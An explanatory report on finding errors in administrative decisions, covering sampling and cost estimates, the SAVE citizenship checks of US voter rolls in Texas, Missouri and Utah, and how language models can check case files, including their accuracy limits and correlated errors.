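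Some agencies might prefer to estimate the total number of errors by adding those they found to the number their risk model predicts for the unread files. *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (2022) describes this approach. The prediction uses every case, but it leaves out any kind of error the model overlooks. Random checks of low-risk files can expose the omission. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) examines how the US Internal Revenue Service could choose returns that probably contain errors while estimating the total across all taxpayers.

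The invented agency could read all its marked files and 14,700 random unmarked ones. Each sampled unmarked file would then have a weight of about 666. If reviewers found 8,000 errors in the marked files and three in the unmarked sample, the estimated total would be about 10,000. But with only three errors in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total would be wide, from about 8,400 to 13,800.

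The large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly reported errors in 1 percent of the 14,700 unmarked files, those 147 files would count as about 98,000 people after weighting. The agency therefore needs a second, independent review of every error they report in the unmarked files.

### Can case-by-case checking scale?

The cost of finding one person depends on where reviewers look. If a reviewer costs the agency £50,000 a year, including overheads, each half-hour check costs about £16:

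| Files read | Chance that a file contains an error | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the screen | 1 in 26 | £410 |
| Random, with no screen | 1 in 1,000 | £15,600 |
| Left unmarked by the screen | 1 in 4,900 | £76,500 |

The last row is the best argument that case-by-case checking cannot scale. Few agencies would pay £76,500 to find one of the 2,000 hidden people, so most of those people would never get their money. Half an hour per file is also optimistic. American unemployment investigations take 10.2 hours, and at that rate the marked files alone would require about 1,300 reviewer-years.

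DWP's experience supports this argument. Its Targeted Case Review, which checks Universal Credit claims one at a time, had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and found something incorrect in 21 percent, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The share fell from 32 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the third. This may be because DWP reached less suspicious claims as it expanded the reviews, but Universal Credit's overall error rate was also falling.

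The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that around 6,000 people were working on the reviews by then. If an average of 3,000 people worked on them during 2024–25, each review took about five hours. The government had provided £447 million for the programme over three years. DWP estimates that the programme saved £581 million in that time, or £1.17 billion including payments DWP expects to avoid later. That is a reasonable return when one claim in five is incorrect. If only one in a thousand were, the same work would find about 1/200 as many errors and cost far more than it saved. An agency with such a low error rate might do better to spend the money improving its software and data.

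Reviewers don't have to find every affected person separately, because one fault can affect many people. Suppose 8,000 of the invented agency's errors come from 20 faults that affect 400 people each, and the screen catches 80 percent of the cases from each fault. If reviewers read 2,000 of the marked files at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case from any given fault. They would probably discover 19 of the 20 faults in 1,000 hours, and the agency could then search its database for other people with the same features. This works only if the screen catches some cases from every fault. A real screen may catch all the cases from one fault and none from another, so reviewers should also read some unmarked files.

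Software can also do much of the checking if the evidence is machine-readable. For example, the agency could compare all 10 million earnings figures with electronic payroll data and send only the mismatches to reviewers. Improving the automated system still requires checking some cases, because the agency has to find out what is wrong with it. It would discover that the scanner misreads digits only by comparing some of the scanner's output with payslips.

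The reply is stronger for faults than for isolated errors. If a clerk mistypes someone's income and no other record shows the true figure, a clear notice and an easy appeal will probably help more than any search the agency can afford.

Checking a file is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, is greater than the cost of the check. At £16 a file, reading the marked files is justified if a wrong decision does more than about £410 of harm, which can be less than a month's housing benefit. Reading random files to find people affected by errors is justified only if the harm exceeds £15,600, as it might if the decision leads to an eviction or leaves someone without medical treatment. The agency should check such decisions before they take effect, since later repayment may not undo the damage.

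Agencies may reach a different answer if they count only their own savings. DWP measures its work on fraud and error mainly by the benefit spending it saves, but finding an underpaid claimant increases spending. The 48,000 disability payments cost it £270 million. DWP also estimates that people missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting a change that would have increased their benefit. It publishes that figure separately from its fraud and error statistics. A search that ranks cases by expected savings would put these people last, even if reviewers could find them cheaply.

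## A worked case: citizenship checks on American voter rolls

Only citizens may vote in American federal elections, but most states require only that people swear they are citizens when they register. Many states now look for noncitizens on their rolls using Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online service of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). SAVE flags a small number of voters as possible noncitizens, and election officials then have to find out whether those voters are citizens.

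### How SAVE checks a voter

The government created SAVE in 1987 to let agencies check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. According to Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, election offices seldom used it before 2025 because they had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number, which they rarely had. In 2025 USCIS dropped the fees and let offices upload thousands of records at once, using Social Security numbers or just the last four digits. It also connected SAVE to data from the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the State Department, which issues passports. A federal judge blocked these changes in June 2026, but the Supreme Court allowed them to resume that September.

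A SAVE search begins with the SSA's citizenship data. If those data show that the voter is not a citizen, SAVE checks other databases, according to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* explains that, until at least December 2025, SAVE could not search DHS's own immigration files without an immigration number, which the SSA often does not have. Many results therefore depended on the SSA's data alone.

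That data is often out of date for people born abroad. Suppose Elena moves from Peru to Texas in 2012 and gets a green card and a Social Security number. The SSA correctly records her as a noncitizen. In 2019 she becomes a citizen and registers to vote, but nobody updates the SSA's record. When Texas uploads its voter roll in 2025, SAVE finds the entry from 2012, cannot locate her immigration file and flags her. The primary record of her citizenship is her naturalisation certificate, which the search did not find.

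People who got their citizenship through a parent can be even harder to identify as citizens. A child with a green card may become a citizen automatically when a parent does, without anyone updating the child's records. Others were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of their citizenship. The Washington Times (2026) reports that USCIS told Congress these were the most common cases in which it wrongly identified someone as a noncitizen. A reviewer may need the parent's papers as well as the voter's to decide such a case.

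States ran about 60 million voter checks through SAVE from April 2025 to spring 2026. By March, DHS had used the system to flag more than 25,000 names as possible noncitizens, or about one for every 2,400 checks. The system had also identified more than 330,000 names of dead people.

### Texas: 2,724 flagged voters

Texas uploaded its whole roll of more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of them. The state had searched by name, date of birth and full Social Security number, so mistaken identity should have been rare. The Texas Tribune reported that Jane Nelson, then the secretary of state, considered the results strong matches but told counties to treat them as weak ones so that they would investigate before removing anyone.

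Counties had to write to voters whose citizenship they could not confirm. Under the rules described by KERA News (2025), those voters had 30 days to send proof of citizenship before the county cancelled their registration. Anyone who lost their registration could get it back immediately by showing proof, even at a polling place. In practice, some counties sent notices without investigating first, and others did not remove voters who failed to reply.

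The state already held better evidence about many of these people. Its driver licence agency, the Department of Public Safety (DPS), keeps copies of the passports, birth certificates and green cards that applicants show. In Collin County, 59 of the 109 flagged voters had registered through DPS. Yet the secretary of state's office did not compare the list with DPS records before sending it to counties.

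Christina Adkins, the state elections director, later gave two reasons, according to The Texas Tribune. The first was that DPS itself uses SAVE, so her office had not expected DPS records to differ much. But a passport copy in a DPS file is independent of SAVE, whatever other databases DPS consults. The second was that time was short. DPS had to check each record by hand, and counties had only until early December to act before the March primary because federal law restricts systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election.

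Timing did constrain the state. When it finally asked DPS to check all 2,724 people, the check took about six weeks, from 4 May to 16 June 2026. A check begun in late October would have left counties almost no time before the deadline. The state could have sent the notices after the primary, but any noncitizens on the list would then have stayed registered for that election.

The secretary of state's office announced the results in a release on 15 September 2026. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) quotes the release at length and cites a Guardian reporter for the number of people the state referred to its attorney general.

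| Outcome for the flagged voters | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be citizens by passport data added to SAVE later | 506 | 19 percent |
| Shown to be citizens in other ways | 72 | 3 percent |
| Referred to the attorney general | 117 | 4 percent |
| Neither shown to be citizens nor referred | 2,029 | 74 percent |

A referral does not prove that someone is a noncitizen, and the 2,029 others are best treated as unresolved. Texas refers people for suspected illegal voting, so some of the others are probably noncitizens who registered but never voted. Others may be citizens who have never had a passport and last visited DPS before they naturalised. Adkins said most of the SAVE data was consistent with DPS records, but a DPS file with a copy of someone's old green card will match SAVE even if that person has since become a citizen.

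In Denton County, north of Dallas, the share of flagged voters who were citizens depends heavily on the unresolved cases. SAVE flagged 84 voters there. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, but county staff had registered them anyway. The county cancelled the other 58 registrations because the voters did not reply or the post office returned the notices. Citizens therefore made up at least 14 percent of those flagged, and 83 percent if all 58 were citizens. Among the 26 people whose status the county established, the share was 46 percent. Failure to answer a letter is weak evidence about citizenship, and Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, fears that some of the voters he removed were eligible.

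In August 2026 the state told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship DPS had confirmed. The Texas Tribune reported at the time that nobody yet knew exactly how many registrations counties had cancelled, or how many of those belonged to citizens.

### One false flag in 31,000, or one in five

The 578 confirmed citizens give two very different error rates:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
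|---|---|---|
| How often did SAVE wrongly flag a voter it checked? | 578 of 18 million | At least 1 in 31,000 |
| How often was a flagged voter a citizen? | 578 of 2,724 | At least 21 percent |

Both rates are correct. The first shows that SAVE was very unlikely to flag a given Texas voter by mistake. But a county clerk with a list of flagged voters should use the second, because her decision concerns only people whom SAVE has already flagged, and at least one in five of them is a citizen. The rates differ so much because noncitizens are rare on voter rolls.

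The first rate is also a poor measure of how well SAVE distinguishes citizens from noncitizens. SAVE flagged only 1 voter in 6,600, so even if every flagged voter had been a citizen, the system would have wrongly flagged just 0.015 percent of voters. A program that picked 2,724 names at random would have had about the same rate.

An average over all voters also understates the risk to those born abroad. An American born in Houston is unlikely to have an SSA record listing her as a foreigner. If a tenth of Texas voters were born abroad and they accounted for all the false flags, their risk would be at least 1 in 3,100, ten times the average.

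The 21 percent describes SAVE in autumn 2025, before DHS added the passport data. If that data had been available from the start, SAVE would have flagged 2,218 people, and the state's review would have found that 72 of them, or 3 percent, were citizens. This counts in favour of the current system, but the 3 percent is also a minimum, because the same 2,029 cases remain unresolved. Passport data can confirm citizenship only for people who have applied for a passport.

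The measured rate also depends on how thoroughly officials check. Early in 2026, The Texas Tribune and ProPublica collected results from 97 counties that had checked DPS records or written to voters. By then, a little over 5 percent of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens. The statewide figure reached 21 percent months later, after the state compared its list with DPS records and newer passport data.

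### The 98 percent accuracy figure

USCIS reported to Congress that SAVE was 98 percent accurate in 2025, down from 99 percent the year before, and it lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent. The Washington Times explains that these figures measure how often federal employees were right when they checked a case by hand, not the accuracy of the automated results states receive after uploading a voter roll.

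The totals confirm that the figure cannot be an error rate for all voter checks. If SAVE had wrongly flagged citizens in 2 percent of 60 million checks, it would have flagged at least 1.2 million people, but it flagged about 25,000. The figure also cannot be the share of flags that are right, which was at most 79 percent in Texas.

Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports using SAVE, called 98 percent pretty good for a government programme. That may be a reasonable view of the manual checks, though USCIS attributes some of the decline to more complex cases and the loss of experienced staff. But a county clerk can't use that figure to judge how far to trust a list that no federal employee has checked name by name.

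### Missouri and Utah

Missouri at first checked only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect. In early November 2025 USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent corrected results. Missouri then gave counties lists based on the corrected data and told them to bar the flagged voters from voting while the state verified the findings.

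Clerks soon recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. The second name on Boone County's list belonged to a man who had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of the clerk's staff, whose initials were on his form. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives that there were better ways than SAVE to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

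In January 2026 the state issued shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error:

| County | First list | Revised list | Removed from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County | 691 | 133 | 81 percent |
| Boone County | 74 | 33 | 55 percent |

These two counties alone had 599 false flags, about one for every ten voters Missouri checked statewide. In Texas the rate was one for every 31,000. The rates probably differ mainly because of which voters each state checked. Texas included millions of people born in the United States, whose citizenship the SSA's data could easily confirm, while Missouri's group probably contained many naturalised citizens with outdated records. An error rate per voter checked therefore means little unless officials also explain whom they checked.

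Missing passport data also affected the results in Missouri. A USCIS official told the state that one voter's result had changed from noncitizen to citizen because DHS had gained access to the data between the first search and a later one. When asked whether it was a problem to suspend voters before verifying the findings, Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that was a "good point". The state planned to write to the people still on its lists and give them 90 days to reply, three times as long as in Texas.

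Utah reported confirmed and likely cases separately. Friedman and Orey describe an audit of more than 2 million voter records in April 2026, which identified 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens. Together, they make up about 1 in 38,000 registered voters. Texas could likewise publish how many of the people in its 2,029 unresolved cases had admitted they were not citizens, how many had shown DPS a green card and how many had not replied.

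### The Bipartisan Policy Center's study

Friedman and Orey work at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that published their full study of SAVE on 7 December 2026. They used information from election offices about what happened after SAVE flagged a voter. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable, but valuable*, reports that Friedman and Orey had detailed data for four jurisdictions. SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked, and 22 percent of those flagged were citizens, according to Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*.

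The Center calls the true share of citizens "likely higher", which implies that the 22 percent includes only people whom officials had shown to be citizens, while unresolved cases still count toward the total flagged. This method gives a sound minimum but not a best estimate. The four jurisdictions are the ones with detailed records, not a random sample of the 29 states whose election offices have signed up to SAVE. Offices that keep good records may also investigate more thoroughly and so confirm more citizens. The 22 percent is close to the 21 percent in Texas, but this adds little evidence if the Texas cases are among those the Center studied.

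The study concludes that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole test of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. Both conclusions fit the Texas figures. SAVE flagged 2,724 of 18 million voters, and at half an hour each, officials could check all of those files in about 1,360 hours, less than one reviewer-year. Even at 10.2 hours each, the time that American unemployment investigations take, the work would need about 17 reviewer-years across the 177 counties with flagged voters. SAVE flags so few people that officials have little excuse for cancelling a registration without checking it individually.

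The Center also proposed using another system, Help America Vote Verification, which the SSA created in 2004 to check the details of people who register with a Social Security number. The system does not check citizenship, and the Center wants Congress to add that check. A service set by law would be more stable for election offices than one that each administration can alter. But the new system would need better citizenship data than the SSA has now, or it would repeat many of SAVE's mistakes.

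### What a flag can justify

Supporters of SAVE can point to people it correctly identified, such as the 14 noncitizens in Denton County, who had answered the citizenship question truthfully and had not voted. Removing them protected them as well as the election, since a noncitizen who votes because of an official's mistake may face prosecution. The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2025), which supports wider use of SAVE, makes this argument about South Dakota, where a fault at the motor vehicle agency automatically registered noncitizens and officials used SAVE to help correct the error.

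Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, says that states decide how to use its results and must investigate when it cannot verify someone's citizenship. That division of work is reasonable if states do investigate, but Missouri suspended voters before investigating, and some Texas counties demanded proof of citizenship without investigating first. Broderick has also said that DHS refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation. DHS can therefore refer a citizen before her county has opened her file, and restoring her registration does not withdraw the referral.

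Critics object that the government rushed an old benefits system into a new use. A USCIS official boasted in June 2025 that his team had tested the revised SAVE and released it to users in two weeks. Broderick denies that the work was reckless or untested. The later corrections to results in at least five states suggest that the tests were not good enough. In November 2025, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* had already called the new system "nascent and untested" and warned that officials had given little thought to protections for flagged voters.

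Nickhel Sus, a lawyer for challengers of the expanded system, argues that it makes voters prove their own eligibility, and that someone who misses a letter may be unable to cast a regular ballot. Texas reduces this harm by letting people restore their registration at the polling place, but only if they have the right document with them. Officials would treat voters more fairly if they searched the state's own files before writing to anyone, and removed voters only on evidence beyond an SSA entry and an unanswered letter.

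### Noncitizens whom SAVE did not flag

All these reviews were backward checks that began with the flagged voters, so they cannot show how many noncitizens SAVE missed. SAVE could miss a noncitizen whose SSA record wrongly lists her as a citizen, because there is no reason to search further once that record shows citizenship. It could also miss a noncitizen who registered with another person's Social Security number.

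Two federal announcements in summer 2026 suggested larger numbers. The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026) linked voting records to government data and counted more than 24,000 noncitizens among the voters, including about 2,500 in Texas. It classified more than 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens, with more than 32 million still to be analysed. In July, DHS said it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ten times as many as SAVE had helped it flag nationwide by March.

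Neither figure measures what SAVE missed. The Census Bureau counted people who voted in 2020, some of whom may have become citizens or left the rolls before Texas used SAVE five years later. Its count could also be too high if the government data was out of date in 2020. In OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), the election expert David Becker says that census data "cannot reliably be matched to voter data". DHS had not explained how it reached its figure of 250,000, which election officials in the four states doubted.

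A random sample of unflagged voters would give a direct answer, but it would have to be large. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged Texas voters were a noncitizen, or about 1,800 people, officials would have to determine the citizenship of about 30,000 voters to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. At half an hour per voter, that would take one reviewer more than nine years, and many citizens would have to look for proof of citizenship.

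A forward check is cheaper. Officials start with people who have shown that they are not citizens and look for them on the roll. Texas tried this in 2019 and announced 95,000 possible noncitizens, but many had naturalised after showing the Department of Public Safety (DPS) a green card. Since 2021, state law has required DPS to share such records every month, and officials look for people who registered before they showed the document. Someone who shows a valid green card after registering was not a citizen when she registered, whereas someone who shows it first may have naturalised before registering. This check avoids the main mistake of 2019, but it cannot find noncitizens who have never shown DPS their immigration papers.

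## Using AI to read the files

Texas took about six weeks to check 2,724 flagged voters by hand. Language models can read scans, letters and caseworkers' notes, so an agency could use one to read millions of files and send only the doubtful cases to people.

### How the check works

Splitting a decision into claims that each state one fact gives a reviewer more to verify than asking a model whether the whole decision was right. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls this step fact decomposition. Search software then retrieves the passages in the file that bear on each claim, and a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. If any claim is contradicted or not found, the case goes to a reviewer with the passages attached.

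Suppose the agency's stored reasons for stopping Ana's housing benefit are that she earned £7,240 in March, that the limit is £1,500 and that no deductions apply. The reasons also take for granted that the payslip is hers, so the model checks four claims:

| Claim | Passage retrieved | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The payslip belongs to Ana | Name and National Insurance number on the payslip, which match her application | Supported |
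| Ana earned £7,240 in March | "Gross pay £1,240" on the payslip | Contradicted |
| The limit in March was £1,500 | The earnings rule in force that month | Supported |
| No deductions apply | None | Not found |

The reviewer sees the payslip line next to the figure in the decision and can spot the misread digit in seconds. A person also has to check the last claim, because an empty search result does not show whether Ana had no deductions or nobody asked her about them.

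The search can fail. Ana's payslip might be labelled "Period 12", the last month of the British tax year, instead of "March". A search for her March earnings could then miss the payslip and return the agency's own letter, which states that she earned £7,240. The model would correctly find that the letter matches the claim and label the claim "supported", and nobody would open the file. But the letter is a derived record that repeats the original mistake. The agency can guard against this by limiting the search to primary records. The same failed search would then return nothing, and the "not found" label would send the case to a person.

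The method also checks only what the decision states. If the law requires pension contributions to be deducted from earnings but the agency's reasons don't mention them, the method has no claim to check. The agency therefore needs a list of every fact that a lawful refusal depends on, and the model should look for evidence of each one.

### A test on hospital records

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by a language model, and the researchers split all the summaries into a total of 13,290 statements. The system, also called VeriFact, searched the patient's notes and labelled each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covered partial support as well as contradictions. One summary stated that doctors had put a patient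 on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact rejected this because the nursing notes recorded that the tube was for a procedure.

Three clinicians from a group of 25 also labelled each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The researchers used the majority label as the reference and brought in further reviewers when all three clinicians chose different labels.

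| Text checked | Two clinicians agreed | VeriFact agreed with the reference, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries, single facts | 88.5 percent | 88.8 percent |
| Model's summaries, whole sentences | 84.7 percent | 92.7 percent |
| Doctors' summaries, single facts | 73.3 percent | 64.9 percent |
| Doctors' summaries, whole sentences | 66.6 percent | 66.8 percent |

The doctors' summaries included information that was missing from the database, such as notes from other wards. VeriFact often labelled such statements "not supported" when the clinicians chose "not addressed". When the researchers merged the two labels, agreement between VeriFact and the clinicians on the doctors' summaries rose to about 79 percent. A benefits agency would need to keep the two labels separate, because a contradiction suggests a wrong decision, while a missing payslip is a reason to write to the employer.

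The search affected the results most. In one version of the system, agreement on single facts fell from 88.8 to 70.9 percent when the software retrieved 5 facts per statement instead of 50. Splitting also caused errors. One summary listed several tests and the diseases they had ruled out, and the model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye.

### Agreement and correctness

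Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But they compare how often VeriFact agrees with a majority of clinicians to how often two clinicians agree with each other, and agreeing with a majority is easier. Suppose clinicians choose between two labels, are each right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 82 percent of statements, but one clinician will agree with the majority of three others on 88 percent.

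On the same assumptions, a typical clinician would have agreed with the majority on about 93 percent of single facts in the model's summaries and 90 percent of sentences. VeriFact was therefore somewhat worse than a typical clinician on single facts and somewhat better on sentences. That is still impressive for a system built on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better.

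The clinicians agreed much less often on the statements that matter most to an auditor, those that at least one of the three marked "not supported". Pairs of clinicians agreed on these only 31 to 34 percent of the time, which is what two-to-one splits would produce. Some drop was inevitable, because this group excludes every statement that all three considered supported. But if clinicians could reliably recognise an unsupported statement, they would have been unanimous far more often. The high overall agreement rate comes largely from easy statements, as it does when reviewers agree mainly on correct files.

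Even perfect agreement would not prove that a statement was true. VeriFact treats the patient's record as correct, although records can contain misdiagnoses and old text that staff have copied forward.

### Whether the quoted passage is enough

Reviewers save time only if the attached passage shows whether the claim is correct. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines, with an exact quotation for every claim. Software checked that the quotations appeared in the guidelines, and another model judged whether they supported the claims.

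Eleven of the 14 models attached genuine quotations to at least 90 percent of their claims, but the share of claims with a genuine quotation that fully supported them ranged from 13 to 78 percent across the models. Claude Opus 5 provided genuine quotations for 98 percent of its claims but full support for only 37 percent. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85 percent, so the model had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it.

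In a benefits file, the quotation "Gross pay £1,240" would have the same weakness, because it does not show whose pay it was or for which month. An agency can easily check that a quotation is genuine by searching the file for the exact words. It should also show the reviewer the whole page, because models have trouble picking out the precise passage within a document, as *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) also found.

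AI judges can be too lenient about whether a source supports a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge and human researchers agreed 69 percent of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85 percent of their disagreements, the AI accepted a claim the researchers rejected. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75 percent. Leniency is a serious fault in an audit because people review the claims the AI rejects but never see the ones it wrongly accepts.

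Some checks only require the model to find a value in a document. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test in which an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered eight questions about scientific articles with 86 to 98 percent accuracy. These rates are good for a single value, but a case file usually contains several. If a decision depends on eight values and mistakes are independent, a model that reads each value with 98 percent accuracy will get all eight right in only 85 percent of files. At 86 percent accuracy, that falls to 30 percent.

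### How much work is left for people

Suppose the invented agency has an AI reader that flags 90 percent of wrong decisions and 0.5 percent of correct ones. It would send about 59,000 of the 10 million files to human reviewers, and about 15 percent of those would contain an error. Reviewing all 59,000 at half an hour each would take 18 reviewer-years. The reviewers would not see the files of 1,000 of the 10,000 people wronged.

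As with the screen, the workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate:

| Correct files marked | Files sent to people | Share of them wrong | Reviewer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 59,000 | 15 percent | 18 |
| 5 percent | 508,500 | 1.8 percent | 159 |
| 9.6 percent | 964,000 | 0.9 percent | 301 |

In the last row, each file contains ten claims and the reader wrongly marks 1 correct claim in 100. One false alarm is enough to send a file to a person, so almost a tenth of the correct files would go to reviewers. To mark only 0.5 percent of correct files, the reader could wrongly mark at most about 1 correct claim in 2,000. Even the best versions of VeriFact disagreed with the clinicians on 7 to 11 percent of statements in the model's summaries. Some of those disagreements were probably the clinicians' mistakes, and payslips are simpler than hospital notes, but an agency should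 not assume that its reader will mark only 0.5 percent of correct files without measuring the rate.

Computing adds a cost for every file, including those that no person opens. The price depends on the model and the length of the file. At 5 pence a file, reading all 10 million would cost £500,000, on top of about £920,000 for the reviewers. The total would be about £160 for each wrong decision sent to a reviewer, compared with £410 for the screen that marked 2 percent of correct decisions. At 50 pence a file, the AI reader would cost more than that screen, at about £660 for each wrong decision sent to a reviewer.

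The agency could reduce both costs by running the cheap screen first and having the AI read only the 207,800 files that the screen marks. If the screen and the AI made mistakes independently, people would receive about 8,200 files and could review them in less than three reviewer-years. About 88 percent of those files would contain an error. Even if the AI had a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it would pass on only about 17,000 files. But the agency would miss 2,800 people instead of 1,000.

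### Checkers that repeat the error

An AI reader can make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In the VeriFact study, the same language model wrote the summaries and judged them. If the model misinterpreted an abbreviation when writing a summary, it could make the same mistake when checking it. An AI reader would also miss Ana's misread digit if the agency gave it the extracted text instead of the image of her payslip.

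Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

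Some of this overlap may come from questions that are confusing or have a wrong official answer, and the overlap could differ for case files. But similar results have appeared in other tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made many of the same errors. It could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

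Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. An agency that uses a strong model to grade a weaker one's decisions could therefore report an error rate that is too low.

Suppose the AI reader misreads the rules in the same way that caused 4,000 of the invented agency's 10,000 errors. It would catch none of those 4,000 and 90 percent of the other 6,000, or 5,400. Its true catch rate would be 54 percent, but a test with planted typing errors would still show 90 percent.

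The agency can reduce the overlap by giving the reader the original scans, withholding the first system's reasoning, and having lawyers write the reader's instructions directly from the law. To find out how much overlap remains, it needs people to check some files that the reader did not mark.

### Correcting the AI's estimate

A random sample of files checked by people can also correct the error rate that an AI reports. This method, called prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, it does not need separate estimates of how often the AI catches errors and raises false alarms.

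Let p be the share of a large set of files that the AI marks as wrong. People then check a random sample that the AI has also read. Let a be the share of the sample that the AI marks and h the share that people find to be wrong. The formula for the mean in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then becomes:

corrected error rate = p − (a − h)

The difference a − h is how much the AI overstates the error rate in the sample. Because the sample is random, the AI should overstate the rate by about the same amount in the large set. If the people are right, the estimate has no systematic bias, even if the AI is inaccurate.

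Suppose an AI marks 1,200 of a town council's 10,000 decisions, or 12 percent. Staff check a separate random sample of 500 decisions:

| | Staff find an error | Staff find no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marked the decision | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| AI did not mark it | 10 | 420 | 430 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

In the sample, the AI marked 14 percent of decisions and staff found errors in 12 percent, so the AI's rate was 2 percentage points too high. Subtracting 2 points from the 12 percent that the AI marked in the large set gives a corrected rate of 10 percent. The staff review alone would have given an estimate of 12 percent, which is higher because the sample happened to contain a higher share of marked decisions than the large set, and so probably a higher share of errors too.

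The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (d − (a − h)²)/m)

Here n is the size of the large set, m is the size of the sample, and d is the share of the sample on which the AI and staff disagree. In this example, d is 30 out of 500, or 6 percent. Using the AI reduces the margin from 2.8 percentage points, for the staff's sample alone, to about 2.2, without taking more staff time.

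The same formula makes the estimate less precise when errors are rare. If the invented agency's AI reader marks 0.5 percent of correct files as errors, its false alarms outnumber the errors it catches by more than five to one. If people check 3,000 files, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.11 for the people's sample alone. The number of false alarms varies by chance from sample to sample, and the correction adds this variation to the estimate.

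A weighted version avoids the problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a form that starts from the people's result and adds only part of the AI's information:

corrected error rate = h + w × (p − a)

Setting the weight w to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the AI out. For the invented agency, the best weight is about 0.15, which makes the margin only about 7 percent narrower than it is without the AI. At such a low error rate, an AI reader is much more useful for choosing which files people should open than for estimating the number of errors.

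All of this requires people to check the sample without seeing the AI's labels. The agency also has to use the same prompt and model version for the sample and the large set, which it can confirm from its logs.

### Michigan's case-reading tool

Michigan uses an AI tool called MiCARA to read applications for SNAP food assistance before staff approve payments. It combines AI with fixed rules to find possible errors and inconsistencies, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

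The state has a strong financial reason to use the tool. Michigan's payment error rate rose from 9.53 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 9.89 percent in 2025, above the 6 percent threshold for sharing benefit costs. McClallen (2026) reports in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* that this could cost the state $300 million. Knezek argued that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, while the tool could eventually scan every case and direct them to the most likely errors. In *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Michigan Advance, 2026), the department said that the tool only flags discrepancies and that staff remain responsible for every decision.

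Because payment errors are common, most of a good reader's flags would be correct. If 10 percent of cases contained an error, and a reader flagged 90 percent of those cases and 5 percent of the correct ones, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises states to review a targeted group of cases because checking all of them before payment is not feasible. A tool like Michigan's could make a first reading of every case feasible, but staff would still have to investigate each case it flagged.

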